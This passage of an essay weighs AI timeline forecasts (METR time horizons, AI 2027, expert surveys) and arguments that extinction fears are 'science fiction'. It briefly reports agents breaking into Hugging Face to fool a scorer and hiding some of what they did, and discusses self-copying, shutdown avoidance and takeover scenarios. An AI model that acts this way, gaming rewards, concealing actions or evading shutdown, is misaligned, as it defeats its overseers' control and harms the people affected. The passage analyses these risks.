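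The evidence for feedback is also weakest for the workplace projection. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but Naam's 16 minutes comes from tasks that real researchers set, many of which were vague. To shorten that wait by three years, AI would have to speed up progress on ordinary research work as much as on tests. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's seven months of records can show whether it does.

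## What forecasters expect and why they differ

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had expected AI systems to take over AI research in about 2030. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland now expected this in 2027. Six months earlier, a panel of AI experts had given a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The two forecasts are for different systems, and neither is for agents that can do a year of human work.

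### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the Automated Coder. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the other two milestones.

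Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast in Planned Obsolescence concerns a milestone similar to the researcher milestone. She asked whether the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff at the end of the year and slow down by less than a quarter.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

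Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI more loosely in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, asks when a developer will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a system must, among other things, assemble a complicated model car and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every occupation.

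| Who | When asked | Event forecast | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one per author) | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | AI research almost fully automated | No median; 10% by the end of 2026 | None |
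| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
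| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 | The same |

The Automated Coder milestone is easier to reach than AI that can do a year of work on most computer-based tasks, because it covers only one occupation. It may not even require the ability to do year-long coding projects, since a company might prefer agents that do week-long pieces very cheaply. The AI Futures Project used to rely partly on METR's time horizons to forecast when this milestone would be reached. In August, the group wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

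A Superhuman AI Researcher has a narrower range of skills than the systems in premise 1, but it must be much better at AI research and choose research directions as well as the best people do. It could presumably do a year of work in AI research, even if it couldn't do a year of accounting. Cotra's target is similar.

AGI as the expert panel defines it is harder to achieve than AI that can do a year of human work. An agent that worked for a year as well as an average employee in most office jobs, though not all, would satisfy premise 1 but fall far short of the panel's definition. AI Impacts' targets are harder still because they include physical work. Alexander's target is the closest to a year of human work, though doing a job involves more than completing a long project. The Metaculus question is easier in that none of its tests would take a person close to a year, but the car task makes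 it harder.

A person can therefore agree with the experts' median date of 2050 and still accept premise 2. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% of 50%). By 2065, the experts' conditional chance reaches 75%, which makes the overall chance 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

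### Definitions and expectations

Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, argues that most debates about dates are really about definitions. But definitions alone can't explain AI Impacts' results, in which changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the median by 69 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later. Much of the gap must come from how the wording led people to think about the question. That is a worse problem than a difference in definitions, because it suggests that neither answer is stable.

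Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. The August update gives forecasts from three people who work together on one model of AI progress, and their median dates for an Automated Coder still span 26 months. They differ far more about how late it could arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to identical questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. It found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

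The panel also answered two questions about METR's time horizon at 80% success, a measure whose definition is not in doubt. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, just over eight months later, and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. The second implies that growth then slows to about a quarter of that pace, with a doubling every two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different experts, but the superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, though a milder one, with 8 hours reached in 2028.

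The choice of definition changes a forecast less if the forecaster expects AI to speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They think automated researchers would quickly build the more general system, so a far stricter definition adds perhaps a year to their dates. Someone who expects steady progress might put decades between the same two milestones. Definitions therefore explain very little of the 23-year gap between the AI Futures Project and the experts if the project is right that automated researchers would speed up progress, and possibly a great deal if it is wrong.

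### Early dates without disaster, and the reverse

Some people who expect powerful AI soon also expect disaster soon. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. This view is unusual even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think they are more likely to happen in a few years than in a few months.

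In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, but only a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by then. Most of that 0.5% came from cases in which AI research had been automated first. Her forecasts imply that if AI research were automated by the end of 2026, the chance of losing control by then would be roughly one in twenty. Her loss-of-control estimate did not cover later years, when most of the danger would come.

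Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think AI's impact by 2040 will most likely be comparable to that of electricity. Of these experts, 57.5% expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out whether they could settle their disagreement about the danger. The worried participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups discussed one another's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

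At the end of the study, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Among the questions they found most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to reduce the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

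The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about danger this century was therefore about how soon AI would gain that much power.

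These forecasts are old. The participants met when GPT-4 was the best model, and METR later estimated its time horizon at four minutes. Part of the crux of their disagreement has since come closer to happening. Agents cooperated in a break-in at Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that a model could keep itself running while its developer tried to stop it. The participants estimated that even a clear result would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

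### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of fast progress. It draws on measured trends, war games and expert feedback, and describes events period by period. In 2027 agents take over programming and then AI research, and each generation builds a more capable successor. The scenario has two endings. In one, companies and governments keep racing, and AI systems kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres (as summarised in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). In the other, people slow down in time to prevent this.

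Readers often assumed the authors thought this would probably happen by 2027. The authors later explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because 2027 can be more likely than any other single year but less likely than all later years combined. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is always less likely to come true than a vague one, but that the detail lets people examine specific claims.

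Several reviews have checked those claims. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were about a month behind the predictions for mid-2025, which were the easiest to get right. In February 2026, the AI 2027 authors graded their own predictions and concluded that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In August they raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

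*AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, AI agents would complete software tasks that take a person more than a year. At 70% to 90% of that pace, they would do so between spring 2028 and spring 2029. At two-thirds of the pace, the worst grade the authors have given their scenario, agents would do so in mid-2029, still within five years of publication.

The grade depends heavily on which measures it includes. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the February figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue was then at 80% of the prediction, and has since passed it. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead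 of the scenario. Naam, using OpenAI's workplace data, finds that the length of task agents can do reliably has fallen increasingly far behind it. Progress can be faster than *AI 2027* predicted inside one company's research programme while being slower in ordinary work, but the evidence for the faster progress is mostly unpublished.

The authors' dates have moved both later and earlier. Antena 3, relaying the Guardian, reported that by January 2026 they expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August it was November 2027. FutureSearch also tracked Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, which moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. It is sensible to change a forecast when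 the evidence changes, but swings of several years within twelve months show that the evidence allows a wide range of dates.

### Who has been wrong

Confident predictions have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that pushing a table moves an object resting on it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this.

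The expert panel's forecast of METR's time horizon soon looked too cautious. On 8 May, three days before the panel's survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected at the end of the year.

People who follow the field more closely have made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Zvi notes, while METR estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic from all causes. In August, even Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven acceleration that his group inferred from METR's report in November. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected models to handle software tasks about 4 times longer than METR's if the results were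 especially easy and cheap to check. The factor now seems to be around 20.

Cotra's errors have been less one-sided. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She predicted about $17 billion a year for the leading companies, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She suspects that an incorrect starting value explains part of the error. For 2026 she first guessed a time horizon of 24 hours. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of about 40 hours suggests that her first guess was too low and her second too high.

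*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, gives a fairer test than most forecasts because it set out in advance what would distinguish slow progress from fast. In its slow scenario, agents would do badly, especially on tasks longer than a few hours, and progress would stay confined to problems with clear answers. In its fast scenario, nearly all of these signs would appear by the end of 2026: agents would work for hours in open-ended settings, they would improve at tasks without clear answers, ordinary users would adopt them, and there would be about one major breakthrough a year, preferably one that let models keep learning from experience.

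By late 2026, agents could do week-long checkable tasks, so the slow scenario had clearly underestimated the length of tasks they could handle. It was more accurate about messy work, since models still do worse than people on METR's judgment tasks. Even on the fast path, the author had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years.

Some bold forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says the company will probably miss that date. The AI Futures Project's November medians will have been too early if AI companies still want their human researchers at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

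### The same data, different dates

A simple model in the August update shows how people can start from the same facts and reach different dates. Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading company. Lifland and colleagues assume that U − 1, the gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate until U reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U at the milestone − 1) ÷ (U today − 1))

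Kokotajlo's median estimates are a doubling time of five months, a milestone at 20 and a speed-up today of 2. These give 21 months, or May 2028. But there is evidence for very different values of U today:

| Speed-up today | Where the number comes from | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of an experiment by METR | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
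| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its experiment underestimated the gain because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably overestimate it. A forecaster who trusts experiments more than surveys will therefore give a later date, even while accepting all the results. All three dates still fall within five years because the model assumes that the gain keeps doubling, and forecasters disagree more about that assumption than about which evidence to trust.

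The November forecasts depend even more on one contested piece of evidence, METR's report. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they name the report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind. The February date, for example, comes from keeping only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

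Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. This weakens any forecast that treats Anthropic as typical of the industry. Zvi, who has warned about fast progress for years, thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

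Other people give less weight to trends and more to how often such predictions have come true. One crude way of doing so is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in N years, and nothing else about it is known, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next n years as

n ÷ (N + n + 1)

AI research became a field in 1956. After 70 years without a machine that can do most human work, the rule gives a chance of about 7% within five years and 25% by 2050. The rule treats 2026 as no more promising than 1976, which is hard to defend when agents have gone from doing minutes of human work to doing a week of it in under four years. Few people rely on the rule or the trend alone. Someone who thinks the trend implies an 80% chance within five years, and gives it the same weight as the rule, ends up at about 43%. Alexander, whose median is 2034, says he leaves room for dates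 after 2045 partly because he feels that dramatic changes usually don't happen.

Forecasters also disagree about whether present methods leave out something essential. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued from AI companies' spending that they must not expect models to learn on the job soon, as people do. The companies pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. This spending would be pointless, he argued, if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

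He acknowledged one reply, that it may be cheaper to teach a common skill once during training than to have every copy learn it separately. This explains the spending on browser and spreadsheet skills fairly well, but it doesn't apply to knowledge that exists in only one workplace, and a year of work involves a lot of that knowledge. Dwarkesh expected slow progress at first and explosive progress later, but Zvi includes him among the people who revised their dates after METR's report.

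Slow adoption explains the remaining differences between forecasts, mostly because people are dating different events. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay complete social change. Alexander estimates this delay separately, giving even odds that less than ten years will pass between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Adding that delay to his median of 2034 suggests the mid-2040s, close to the date that superforecasters give for AGI. The later date is more useful to an employer or a finance minister making plans, while the earlier one is more relevant to someone worried about losing control of an agent, since that danger doesn't depend on adoption.

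## Why some call the concern science fiction

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026 that fears of human extinction from AI were "much more science fiction than science". According to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he granted that AI carries risks, including from its cybersecurity abilities.

People who call the concern "science fiction" can mean at least six different claims, and they often mean several of them. Some of these claims, if true, would make one of the four premises less likely. Others are about people's motives or priorities, which don't affect whether a premise is true.

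| Claim behind the label | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The scenario resembles films and novels | Premise 3, if a good story has made the harm seem likelier than it is |
| It credits software with wants | Premise 3, for agents that act against their developers but not for misuse |
| Nothing could refute it | The evidence for premises 3 and 4 |
| Earlier alarms about AI were wrong | Mainly premise 2 |
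| It draws attention from present harms | Priorities |
| It serves companies that sell AI | Motives |

### Stories with ten steps

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is not the killer software of the movies, which springs to life and decides to murder everyone. But an idea's appearance in fiction is not evidence for or against it. Novelists described journeys to the moon long before anyone made one, and they also described time machines, which nobody has built.

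A better argument concerns how stories affect judgement. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories about AI disasters. The stories make such disasters easy to talk about, the researcher said, but that doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that extra detail can make a statement seem more probable even though it makes the statement less probable. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) recounts their best-known example. People read a description of a woman named Linda and judge which is more likely, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

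A story about AI can mislead readers in the same way. Suppose it needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Readers may find every step plausible and conclude that the story will probably come true, even though its chance is about 11%. This is a good reason to doubt any scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*.

The fact that a scenario requires ten steps is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will cause some great harm than to doubt the scenario itself. If the fourth step fails, the scenario is wrong, but other events could lead to a similar result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore adds the chance of a permanent catastrophe outside the chosen scenario to the chance of one within it. Leaving out the chance of a catastrophe outside the scenario means assuming that it is zero.

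*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for two paths. "P(doom)" is the usual name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that developers build AI powerful enough to transform the economy, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is badly aligned, and p₄ the chance that people can't correct it even if it is well aligned. If all four are 50%, the probability of a takeover by badly aligned AI is 12.5%. A takeover by well-aligned AI that people can't correct adds about 6 percentage points, for a total of about 19%.

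But both paths include p₁ and p₂, so the total can never exceed 25%, however many endings someone adds. If developers can't build the agents described in premise 1, no scenario that needs them can happen.

Sceptics can also misuse the ten-step calculation. Carlsmith points out that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. He treats estimates based on his own premises as lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of them are false.

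### What the films leave out

Films about AI tend to skip practical obstacles. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* notes that AI depends on power, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, and argues that cutting one of these off would stop a hostile machine in most scenarios.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn this thought into a formal argument. Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach dangerous weapons and then fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each step. They cite *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, which compares such a system's dependence on people with people's dependence on the plants that make oxygen.

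Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are of little use, because it could break into networks, manipulate people and store copies of itself in many places. They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds one, but developers would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory joined it.

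Their reply depends on defining a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. An agent that can do a year of skilled work could fall far short of that. Passwords, spending limits and power switches would still be useful against it if somebody noticed the problem in time. These checkpoints are therefore a reason to give the loss-of-control version of premise 3 a lower probability, but they do less to prevent harm that happens quickly or goes unnoticed.

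### Software and wants

Andreessen also argued that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* quotes the remark and objects that it makes several questionable assumptions. A January 2026 opinion article in China Daily made a similar case, accusing people who fear AI of attributing "insidious agency" to a program that does what its designers made it do.

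The science fiction objection has some merit. People readily see intentions in anything that talks, and a language model has no evolutionary history of fighting for food or status. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating such models as human, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative agents seem vivid, though it says researchers still need to establish how large this effect is.

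However, the argument for concern doesn't require AI systems to have feelings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they wanted anything. In the sense that matters here, an agent has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to some result and finds another way when one is blocked. A chess program, for example, has no desire to win, but it can usually be expected to capture an undefended queen.

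China Daily's point about design also assumes that developers choose a model's behaviour directly. They choose how to train it, and the resulting behaviour can surprise them.

The objection counts against stories in which machines hate people or long for freedom, but it doesn't apply to misuse. It also doesn't settle whether training will produce agents that seek power at people's expense. Thorstad's doubts on that question are much stronger than Andreessen's.

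### What experts know about the argument

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, to find out why they disagree so much about the danger (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10% responded.

Respondents rated their knowledge of eight technical ideas, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is far more than premise 1 requires.

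| Statement | Share who agreed before reading |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
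| People can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

Respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might not control. If the same people rated all the statements, at least 19% thought both that AGI was too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some experts who would dismiss the scenario may therefore still support work on preventing it.

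Many respondents didn't know the terms safety researchers use to make their case. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument for expecting agents to seek power, or knew only the name. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, or knew only the name. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest.

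Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data give this only modest support. People who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the view that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the concern may have come first. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading about the danger should have changed more minds. None of the texts used in the survey had a clear effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

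The sample has other limits. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. A much larger survey by University College London reached over 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not".

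### A theory that fits every result

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will help destroy the world. They replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that current training methods will produce superintelligent systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

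In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) want Yudkowsky and Soares's book to offer a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, so that people can test it now, without an actual hostile superintelligence. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as support for their theory, but say a model that behaves well was trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work is plotting to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

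Some skeptics also doubt that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. They expect that AI systems, like Microsoft, will for a long time be too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but unable to take over the world. People would use that time to find and correct faults, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Readers replied to the essay in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from present models proves little. If a person can think of a way to deceive a training process, a future model might think of it too. Another complained that Barnett and colleagues had attacked one book instead of looking for the best version of the argument.

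Both replies have some force, but if the theory predicts nothing unusual until the disaster, as in the first reply, then ordinary observations can't support it either. It could still be true, since many true claims are hard to check, but it can't justify near-certainty. The same goes for p(doom) estimates in general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating them and that each reflects one person's assumptions.

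The four premises are easier to test than the book's theory. Premise 2, for example, will have been wrong if agents still can't do a year of work at the end of 2031. The premises also don't include the claim that everyone will die. Critics sometimes miss this difference between a possible danger and a certain one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that the book and *AI 2027* both assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But *AI 2027* includes an ending in which people slow down in time.

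The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and the people they criticise. Worried readers can point to agents that knowingly did harm and hid some of what they had done. But the agents at Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, and Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) as one of the most plausible risks because existing systems do it. A better test would be whether later agents pursue aims unrelated to any reward in their training.

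### Earlier alarms

The science writer Philip Ball says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. If their predictions have usually been wrong, people should discount the next one.

An AI researcher recalls in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) that by 2012, after several waves of excitement had come to nothing, most colleagues no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the old worries again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction. The writer came to believe that the reasons for this dismissal were mainly cultural and historical.

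A record of failed forecasts is a fair reason to be cautious about premise 2. But forecasters have also underestimated recent progress, so the record is better evidence for a wide range of dates than for a late one. It has less bearing on premise 3, because someone who misjudges when a machine will arrive can still be right about what it could do.

The record of failed extinction warnings is also hard to interpret, because nobody would be left to record a correct one, and survivors would find only false alarms in any case. Smaller disasters do leave survivors, so the absence of a mass-casualty disaster caused by a rogue AI is some evidence against the claim that present systems are extremely dangerous, though it is little evidence about agents that don't exist yet.

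Some warnings look mistaken only because people acted on them. In 1889 a telegraph worker died on New York's overhead electric wires, and residents demanded that companies bury the wires. Electricity is much safer now, but that doesn't mean the residents were wrong to worry.

### Attention and present harms

Some critics argue, without addressing the premises, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. In 2023 a researcher told VentureBeat that such talk "displaces visibility and resources" from people who work every day on making models safer.

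Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Each of three groups read five headlines with short introductions, on extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

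Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

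In one contrary result from the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear again in the third study, which had 4,800 people.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't quickly make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show whether newspapers have space for both subjects or whether funders move money from one to the other. They also took place two years before the debate reached its present size. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views.

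Someone can call the concern science fiction without claiming that it distracts people from current threats. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that Hoes announced her results by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", and those results were evidence that the fear does not distract people.

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, critics claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus new laws there too. The researchers find little support for these claims. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They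 accept that there are some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

A handful of examples from 2024 can't rule out that some money or attention has moved. One of the seven authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, although readers can check the examples themselves. The complaint about distraction remains plausible for particular budgets and committees, but the evidence doesn't support it in general.

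In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that talk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention very well. They argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Even if concern about a distant danger were proven to distract people from nearer harms, all four premises would be as likely as before. The distraction would at most be a reason to spend less on the distant danger. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Security against model theft and hacking by AI agents, for instance, would be useful whether the first victim was a hospital next month or a government in ten years.

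### Who gains from the fear

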